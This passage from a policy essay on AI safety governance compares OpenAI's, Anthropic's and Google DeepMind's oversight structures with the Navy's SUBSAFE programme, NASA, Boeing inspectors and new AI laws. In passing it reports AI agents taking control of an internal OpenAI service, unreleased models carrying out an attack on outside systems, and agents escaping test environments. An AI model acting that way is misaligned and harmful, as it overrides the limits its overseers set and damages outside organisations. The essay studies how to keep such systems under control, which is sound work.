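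OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company takes all safety concerns seriously, has internal channels for raising them and acts promptly on reported weaknesses. According to Yang, he also acknowledged that the company needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

Reports about OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks, are harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reported that in late 2025 the company was recruiting a head of preparedness at a salary of about $550,000. The following August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the team's work among existing teams as it prepared to go public. OpenAI told TNW that it had not disbanded the team and that its research leaders all reported to the head of safety (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI delayed work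 on its Astra model over hacking risks, so someone there could still slow a model down. To judge the reorganization, an outsider would need to know whether the researchers kept their staff and their say over releases.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that accompany OpenAI's major launches, resigned that autumn and called for safeguards like the nuclear industry's, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). He wrote that the company's "culture is broken". In passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he blamed a habit of releasing models and fixing problems afterwards, which "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Robinson was well placed to notice if managers had toned down safety reports for appearances, but in those passages he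 objects to trial and error. OpenAI replied that it keeps improving its safety measures.

### The dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI also fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, that autumn. It said they had broken "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

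Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation. He was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but the three argued that OpenAI was still writing the rules for such work. Balesni had discussed ways of keeping models' reasoning readable with people at other companies, and said he had removed sensitive details first. Wang had opened an executive's email by accident and reported it within minutes. The three denied leaking a story about OpenAI's model designs to the press.

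OpenAI says its policies are clear, while the researchers say the rules did not yet exist. A dated copy of the policy would largely settle this. It would also help to know whether OpenAI fires employees who share equally sensitive material with a business partner. The dismissals would look like ordinary enforcement if it does, but much more like an attempt to control what outsiders learn if it punishes only those who share information with safety groups.

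The letter also contains evidence in OpenAI's favour. Korbak and colleagues wrote that until the week of the dismissals, staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. They also wrote that they were proud of the company's work with outside investigators. People who have just lost their jobs have little reason to invent such praise. But Korbak and colleagues now worry that staff are afraid to speak. If they are right, managers may hear fewer warnings and could mistake a drop in recorded concerns for progress.

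### Doubts about unreleased models

Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. She spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and some feared executives would choose profits over safety. These complaints are serious, but they concern money and judgment more than image.

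One proposal is to keep the strongest models inside the companies. That would protect the public from some misuse but also hide many failures from journalists and customers. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face attack, so an internal model can still hurt outsiders. If a developer cancelled a release because of the danger and then ran the same model internally with weaker monitoring, that would suggest, under the secrecy test, that it was worried mainly about harms people could see.

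Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Mills, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it might slow down even at a cost, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's delay is reassuring because few outsiders would have noticed if the company had skipped it.

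Anthropic's frankness about danger is hard to weigh as evidence, because the company has built much of its reputation on taking danger seriously and candour may also help its image. In September, its head of alignment wrote publicly that AI development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". Punishing such statements would be a worse sign, but Anthropic's choices about its internal models are more informative than what it says.

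### Who talks to reporters

People who are content at work rarely call journalists. If only 1 percent of a company's 5,000 employees are deeply worried, that is still 50 people, enough for a reporter to find two dozen sources. The worried employees may know more than the others, especially if they work on safety, but the number of sources doesn't show how common their view is.

Korbak and colleagues mention a petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, that 394 OpenAI employees signed. That is far more people than any reporter interviewed, so the concern is hard to dismiss as the complaint of a few. But a petition includes only people who agree with it and are willing to sign, and this one was about the pace of AI development, so it provides little evidence about whether the company treats danger as an image problem.

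Secretive companies can look better than open ones that behave the same way. Before May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged former staff from describing those agreements, and the company looked better than it would have if they had been freer to speak. When no employee has publicly complained about a developer, the reason may be a good culture or legal agreements that keep staff quiet. In its *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, credited OpenAI as the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Outsiders still can't tell from the policy whether employees dare to report what it allows them to.

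An anonymous survey of all staff at every developer, run by an outside body using the same questions, would be more useful than further leaks. It could ask whether, in the past six months, people had seen managers close a safety concern without fixing it, and what reason the managers gave, such as cost, schedule, publicity or new evidence. The surveyors should publish each company's response rate. If nine in ten employees reply at one company and two in ten at another, the second company's answers may come mostly from the people with the least to fear.

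## Internal structures that keep safety decisions about safety

Directors can learn from an anonymous survey that managers are closing safety concerns for the wrong reasons, but the survey gives nobody the power to keep a concern open. At the pressure cooker company's third meeting, the engineer could argue that the lock still needed replacing, and the others could close the item anyway. The meeting would have gone differently if an inspector who did not report to sales or communications had had the power to stop the production line.

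Organizations have tried several ways to build in that kind of resistance.

| Structure | What it blocks | What it needs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent safety authority | Managers closing a danger without fixing it | Power to stop work, its own money and a separate boss | It comes to depend on the managers it checks |
| Protected reporting | Supervisors softening or dropping a warning | Safety from punishment and a recipient outside the reporter's chain of command | Staff don't trust it, or nobody acts on the reports |
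| Board oversight | Executives choosing what directors hear | Original reports and direct contact with safety staff | Directors see only summaries |
| Internal audit | Safeguards that exist only on paper | Free access to records and an auditor whom executives cannot dismiss | Auditors check documents instead of equipment |

### The Navy after the Thresher

The American submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. In *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, Sullivan (2003) told a congressional committee that the Navy believes a pipe joint failed and flooded the engine room, salt water short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor shut down. The Navy believes ice then blocked the system that should have emptied the ballast tanks and brought the submarine up.

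The Navy had some warning. The Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last shipyard stay, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, as many as they could without delaying the vessel. Fourteen percent of those were substandard, which implied more than 400 bad joints in the whole submarine. According to Invention & Technology's *What Sank The Thresher?*, workers built nuclear power plants to exacting tolerances but treated the design criteria for the rest of a submarine as goals.

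Within two months the Navy created SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only the parts that keep water out and let a submarine surface after flooding. It divides responsibility among three offices. A technical authority sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. Programme managers look after cost and schedule but must meet those requirements. A safety and quality office audits the work, including work at Navy headquarters.

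Before a submarine's sea trials, the programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official, with the other two offices present. Any of the three can stop the process until somebody resolves the problem, and the official must confirm that all three agree. The evidence is signed records of each weld, test and repair, and the Navy will not certify a submarine without them, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done", as Sullivan put it.

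These rules make it hard for a manager to treat a danger as some other kind of problem. A bad joint counts as a departure from the technical requirements until someone with no responsibility for the schedule accepts it in writing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) also found that the Navy granted few exceptions and that SUBSAFE was relatively immune to budget pressure.

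Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines to causes other than combat, or one every three years. At that rate it would have lost about 13 more by 2003. It lost one, the Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard and was not certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. According to NAVSEA, the command that runs the programme, no certified submarine has ever been lost.

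The difference is too large to be chance, but SUBSAFE may not account for all of it. Submarines changed a great deal over those decades, and the early losses include primitive boats. Sullivan was also not a neutral witness, since he was in charge of the programme's technical requirements. Still, it is hard to find another safety structure with a record this long.

SUBSAFE has had failures too. Reviews in the mid-1980s found complacency "fostered by past success", and people had again begun to treat standards as goals rather than requirements. The Navy set up the separate safety and quality office in 1985, after ordering an evaluation of the whole programme. From 1985 to 2017, Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, falsified strength and toughness results for more than 240 batches of steel meant for submarine hulls. Because the programme relies on signed records,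 one dishonest signer could go undetected for three decades. No hull is known to have failed because of the falsified results.

### NASA's copy

After the Challenger accident, NASA set up a safety office at headquarters that was meant to be independent. But its head had no direct authority over safety work elsewhere, and safety staff at the space centres still got most of their money from the programmes they were checking. Congress's auditors reported in 1990 that NASA "did not have an independent and effective safety organization". In 2002 a task force proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to every launch. NASA had not adopted the proposal when it lost Columbia the next year.

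The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended a technical authority like the Navy's. Another of the board's models was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that independently checks the U.S. Air Force's rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9 percent of the time, compared with 14.6 percent for commercial ones, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. The board's chairman, Harold Gehman, wanted the new process in place before cost and schedule pressure returned. He did not want safety to depend on "the intervention of management", according to SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*.

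NASA followed the Navy's design closely. It gave "warrants" to experts in particular shuttle systems or engineering disciplines, paid them from a central fund and kept them out of the programme managers' chain of command. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had as much authority as a programme manager, and headquarters settled disputes between the two.

This arrangement lasted about a year. In early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. Engineers there still did not report to programme managers, so this was not a full return to the old system. They also knew the hardware well, but many of them did engineering work for the projects, so they were closer to the work they had to judge.

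NASA used the new arrangement in June 2006, when its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might still break off the fuel tank. Griffin overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew safely. In the Navy's system, either objection would have stopped the launch until someone resolved it. NASA's objectors had no such power, but the final decision-maker heard their objections in full, which had not happened before the Challenger launch.

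The shuttle flew 22 more times after Columbia without another fatal accident, but this is weak evidence that safety had improved. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and at that rate it would have had about a two-in-three chance of completing 22 flights safely. Some of the experts who reviewed NASA's return to flight doubted that its habits had improved. They described "smugness substituting for knowledge" in an appendix quoted in *Report Questions Some NASA Procedures* (Kestenbaum, 2005).

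### Boeing's delegated inspectors

More than 1,000 Boeing employees approve designs and inspect aircraft for the FAA. They are supposed to do this work independently of Boeing, which pays and promotes them. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress ordered an expert panel to review the arrangement. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and conducted over 250 interviews for the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, published in February 2024.

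Boeing had already moved these employees into an organization separate from its design engineers, with an ombudsperson to advise them. The panel agreed that this left fewer opportunities to interfere with them. But managers could still retaliate through salaries and through the rankings Boeing uses to choose whom to lay off temporarily. Some engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones, so they were independent only "on paper". An employee's company supervisor could also take part in the annual audit of that employee's work for the FAA.

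Boeing's reporting channels had similar weaknesses. A manager might have to investigate a report from within their own chain of command. Employees doubted that Boeing's "Speak Up" system was anonymous and preferred to tell their managers, but the panel could not verify that these concerns were recorded or the problems fixed. Employees who filed reports did not always hear what happened next. Boeing did not supply any of the figures the panel requested to show whether its reforms worked.

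The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations, most of them addressed to Boeing. But FAA staff described cases in which the agency's managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled the FAA's oversight team without consulting it. Independent inspectors need the support of the authority they work for, or the company can appeal to someone more senior.

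In September 2025, the FAA announced that a Boeing employee had pressed a delegated inspector to sign off a 737 MAX to meet the company's delivery schedule, although the inspector had found that the aircraft did not comply with the standards (FAA, 2025). The FAA included this case in proposed fines totalling $3.1 million. The inspector's judgement was correct. A colleague might also press a submarine inspector to sign, but in the Navy one office is responsible for the schedule and another for the sign-off.

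In July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the final safety certificates for all its 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. Since the previous September, the FAA and Boeing had issued them in alternating weeks and reached similar findings (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). The comparison is useful evidence about the quality of Boeing's inspections, but weaker evidence about whether its inspectors could resist pressure, because everyone at Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing results. The FAA will keep its own inspectors in the factories and have them look for defects earlier in production.

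### How pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard, after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when they could descend. Weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

The FAA set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The following year NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports and began the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details before anyone else sees a report. They then add it to a public database and send alerts about urgent hazards to people who can fix them.

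Pilots also have a selfish reason to report. The FAA will not impose a fine or suspension for a violation if the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days, the violation was inadvertent, and the pilot had no other violation in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation, and the protection does not cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives more than 100,000 reports in a typical year.

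Warnings sent to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System bypass supervisors and company lawyers. But NASA can only pass them on, so a dangerous runway stays dangerous until the airport or the FAA acts. The reports also can't show how common a mistake is, because pilots can avoid some FAA penalties by reporting within ten days, which encourages them to report when they fear punishment.

Anonymity alone is not enough. NASA also had an anonymous safety reporting system for its own staff, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that staff still had difficulty getting dissenting opinions up the agency's hierarchy. Pilots benefit from reporting to an organization that neither employs them nor can punish them. Staff at AI developers have no close equivalent. If they did, an engineer at one company could report how an agent escaped its test environment, and the independent body could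 remove the confidential details and warn engineers at every other company.

### What directors need to see

A board can overrule the chief executive only about dangers it knows of. In 2015, three people died after ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell was contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder's case against the directors to proceed in 2019, noting that managers had received reports of contamination for years but that these reports did not appear in the board's minutes. Directors had instead heard some favourable news about food safety.

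To avoid this, a board's safety committee should receive these documents directly from the people who wrote them:

- the original text of any warning that a danger could kill or seriously injure someone;
- written objections from safety staff to a release, and management's answers;
- a list of urgent repairs that are overdue;
- every decision by an executive to overrule the safety staff;
- audit findings, including those that managers dispute.

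Lawyers and communications staff can put their advice in a separate note, so directors still see the original document. The committee should also meet the head of safety without other executives present, because even an unedited document is easier to explain away when its author is absent.

Internal auditors check whether the company does what managers tell the board it does. Under the usual professional standard, the head of internal audit answers to the board, which also approves that person's appointment, dismissal and pay. Auditors should also test whether safeguards work, which BP's auditors apparently did not do before the Texas City explosion.

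Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019, after the crashes, and began using safety measures to set executives' pay. The expert panel calculated that product safety accounted for only about 4 percent of the 2022 annual bonus. A small share might still influence executives if they could lose the rest of the bonus over a serious safety failure, and Boeing had adopted rules for reclaiming some pay in such cases. But the bonus formula alone gave executives much more reason to focus on other goals.

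### OpenAI's committee and reporting line

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has considerable formal power. Under terms the company agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, the committee belongs to the nonprofit foundation that controls the business. It can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own safety framework would allow the release. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University.

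The foundation's board chooses the committee's members. In October 2025, nearly all of the board's directors except Kolter, including the chief executive, Sam Altman, also sat on the board of the business. Most of the people who could remove a stubborn committee member were therefore also responsible for the company's profits. When the Associated Press asked Kolter that November whether the committee had ever stopped or delayed a release, he declined to say because its proceedings are confidential. OpenAI held back its Astra model in August 2026, which shows that somebody at the company can slow a release, but not that the committee made that decision.

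OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains how a warning might reach the committee. It covers employees, interns and contractors, and its definition of a safety concern includes harm to people who have never used an OpenAI product. Staff can raise a concern with colleagues, with the Compliance team or through an anonymous line, which Compliance also runs. OpenAI (2026) says the line has existed since April 2024.

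OpenAI's policy lets staff go to a regulator, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company first, and it forbids retaliation against those who do so in good faith. OpenAI also says it cannot identify people who use its anonymous line. The policy does not give staff the same freedom to talk to journalists, and it lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

OpenAI treats a report of danger less formally than a report of misconduct. When someone reports misconduct such as fraud or harassment, it aims to reply within two business days, assigns an investigator after checking for conflicts of interest, and normally gives an update within 30 days. When someone reports a safety concern, Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior executives, an internal safety group or the board's committee. Under OpenAI's policy, this second process has no deadline and is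 not a formal investigation.

The review is meant to determine whether the "right decision makers" had enough information. If they did, Compliance can close the matter as a business or policy decision. This is sensible when experts disagree in good faith about a difficult technical question, and Compliance staff should not overrule them. But it offers little protection when the right decision makers have all the facts and are worried about the wrong thing. At the pressure cooker company's third meeting, the managers knew that the lock wore out, so a review like this would have found that the right people had made an informed decision.

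At OpenAI, Compliance, which is part of management, decides which safety concerns the directors see. This is the main weakness, and OpenAI could fix it fairly easily by sending the board's committee the original text of every serious safety concern, along with Compliance's opinion.

### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees elect a majority of the company's board and cannot directly hold the company's stock. They also choose their own successors, so neither executives nor investors can easily pack the trust with allies. The trust has appointed directors, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025. It cannot stop a release itself and could only choose directors willing to do so, which would take much longer than a release decision usually allows.

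According to Fortune, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the vote on almost everything except the trust's board seats. The share carries those votes as long as at least three of the founders stay involved. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely, and that together with employees they can overrule the trust. He also thought the trust looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body".

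The founders' control could protect safety decisions from shareholders who want faster growth, since no outside investor can outvote the founders if they think a model is too dangerous. But it doesn't protect against the founders' own mistakes, and their wealth and reputations depend on the company. The arrangement works well only if the founders are already willing to put safety first.

Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model was safe to release. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the officer's role that year. Staff could anonymously tell the officer about possible breaches of the policy, and reports about the officer's own conduct went to the board. Anthropic has admitted some breaches, such as finishing a set of tests three days late. That breach was minor, but publishing it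 showed that someone was checking whether deadlines were met. The officer helps run the company, so this reporting channel is less independent than the Navy's safety office.

### Embedded evaluators and Google DeepMind

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer's offices but belongs to an outside organization. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic is willing to accept such evaluators but will adopt the other measures in the *Pacing the Frontier* petition only if the whole industry does.

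The Navy similarly assigns a supervising authority to every contractor that works on its submarines. The supervisors represent the Navy, which as the customer can refuse to accept the vessel. Outside evaluators at an AI developer have no comparable power. The developer can set their terms or ask them to leave, as the limits on the METR investigation at OpenAI showed. Evaluators would be much more effective if they could report serious disagreements directly to a regulator and if the developer had to explain publicly any decision to end their stay early.

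Google DeepMind relies mainly on internal councils. Under the 2025 version of its safety framework, these councils review what to do when tests show that a model is approaching a dangerous level of ability. Google's executives appoint their members. Google publishes many of its test results, but outsiders can't tell from them whether a council ever objected to a release.

According to the Wall Street Journal, DeepMind's leaders spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure that would give them more independence, partly because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, when AI was still far less valuable. The negotiators had wanted to secure the structure before that changed.

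| Body | Can it stop a release? | Who chooses its members | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Yes, on paper | The foundation's board | Its chair would not say in 2025 |
| Anthropic's trust | Only by changing the board | The trustees | It has appointed directors |
| Anthropic's scaling officer | Jointly with the chief executive, under the 2024 policy | Anthropic | The company reported minor breaches of its policy |
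| Embedded evaluators | No | An outside body, with the developer's consent | Outsiders made a short investigation at OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind's councils | They advise and review within Google | Google's executives | Outsiders can't see their objections |

None of these bodies combines the main features of the Navy's structure: a permanent power to stop work and independence from the people who want the work finished. OpenAI's committee comes closest to having that power, and Anthropic's trust comes closest to having that independence.

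### What the law adds

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives some of these channels legal backing. Large frontier developers must let staff who assess or manage catastrophic risks report serious dangers anonymously. The developer must update the reporter every month and share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This goes further than OpenAI's January policy, which promises a message when the review ends. An engineer who notices a danger outside their normal job may not qualify for the law's special protection, though other whistleblower laws may help.

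SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. A short deadline removes the excuse OpenAI gave in Australia, that it wanted to understand more of the facts before telling anyone.

These deadlines might not have helped Services Australia, however. The laws require developers to tell the state government, but not every organization whose systems a model has entered. California's definition of a critical incident also focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so a break-in that exposes only health statistics may not count. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring developers to notify the victims of any unauthorized access, without first deciding how serious it was.

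Illinois has gone further on audits with SB 315, which was signed in July 2026 and takes effect at the start of 2027. It requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028. An audit could detect a reporting line that nobody uses or a safety committee that never sees a warning, depending on what the auditor can examine. Auditors who only confirm that a developer has a framework would repeat the mistake of BP's auditors. If they can read the original warnings and talk to the people who wrote them, they could find out what happened to the warnings.

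In Britain, the Public Office (Accountability) Bill, introduced in September 2025, would create a broader duty to tell the truth. It would require public authorities and officials to be candid with inquiries and investigations, and would make it a crime to mislead the public in seriously improper ways. Campaigners call it the Hillsborough Law, after a 1989 football stadium disaster that killed 97 people and that police falsely blamed on the fans. In January 2026 the government postponed the bill's next stage in the House of Commons during a dispute over how it should apply to the intelligence services.

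Such a duty would have applied directly to the officials who defended Britain's record on infected blood. It would affect AI developers much less, because it mainly covers public bodies and companies with public responsibilities. Even for them, it would apply mostly after something had gone wrong. Honest answers to an inquiry would come too late for the owner of a dangerous cooker who should have been warned a year earlier.

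### Whether the structures become symbols themselves

Any of these structures could become another form of symbolic compliance. After a disaster, an organization can appoint a safety chief and announce a new committee, then carry on much as before. Vaughan, in *NASA Revisited*, described official investigations as "rituals of risk and error" that follow every disaster. NASA's safety office after Challenger and Boeing's new reporting lines after the 737 MAX crashes both seemed worse to the people working under them than they looked on an organization chart.

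What happened when somebody objected is a better test of a safety authority's power than how often it has said no. An authority that never stops anything may be powerless, or managers may respect it so much that they fix problems before asking for approval. At NASA in 2006, the administrator overruled two senior officials, but he had to do it openly and give a reason. A board could ask for the last five objections, the evidence behind each, what changed as a result and whether the objectors are still in their jobs. If a company that releases powerful AI models has had no objections, its directors should ask the safety staff why, without their managers in the room.

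Critics could also say that a young technology company cannot imitate a navy. SUBSAFE draws on decades of engineering experience, and the Navy can order people to follow procedures. An AI developer may release several models in the time a shipyard needs to overhaul one submarine. If the developer required three signatures for every experiment, its researchers might stop doing useful safety work or find ways around the rules.

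This objection is weakest on size. OpenAI and Anthropic have thousands of employees and can spend billions of dollars on computing, so they can afford a safety office with its own budget. The concern about speed is stronger, but SUBSAFE has a narrow scope, and the Navy set it up less than two months after the Thresher sank. A developer could likewise limit the power to stop work to a few decisions, such as releasing a much more capable model or letting agents use the internet during a hacking test, and let most experiments go ahead as they do now.

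The hardest part of the Navy's approach for AI developers to copy is the evidence. The Navy can test whether a pipe joint will hold at a given depth, but AI developers have no equally reliable test of whether a model will pursue aims they did not intend. A safety officer who demanded proof might therefore have to block every release, and one who accepted weak evidence might approve anything. Separate authority settles who decides how much uncertainty is acceptable, and keeps that decision away from the person whose bonus depends on the release date, but it doesn't solve the scientific problem.

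Developers can also demand firm evidence about simpler things, such as whether monitoring covers every run in which an agent has access to tools, whether a test environment is cut off from the internet, and whether the person on call knows how to pause the test. OpenAI could see in July 2026 that its agents had taken control of an internal service, even without a complete theory of alignment. An independent officer could have kept the hacking tests stopped until somebody showed, with records that another team could check, that the agents could no longer get out.
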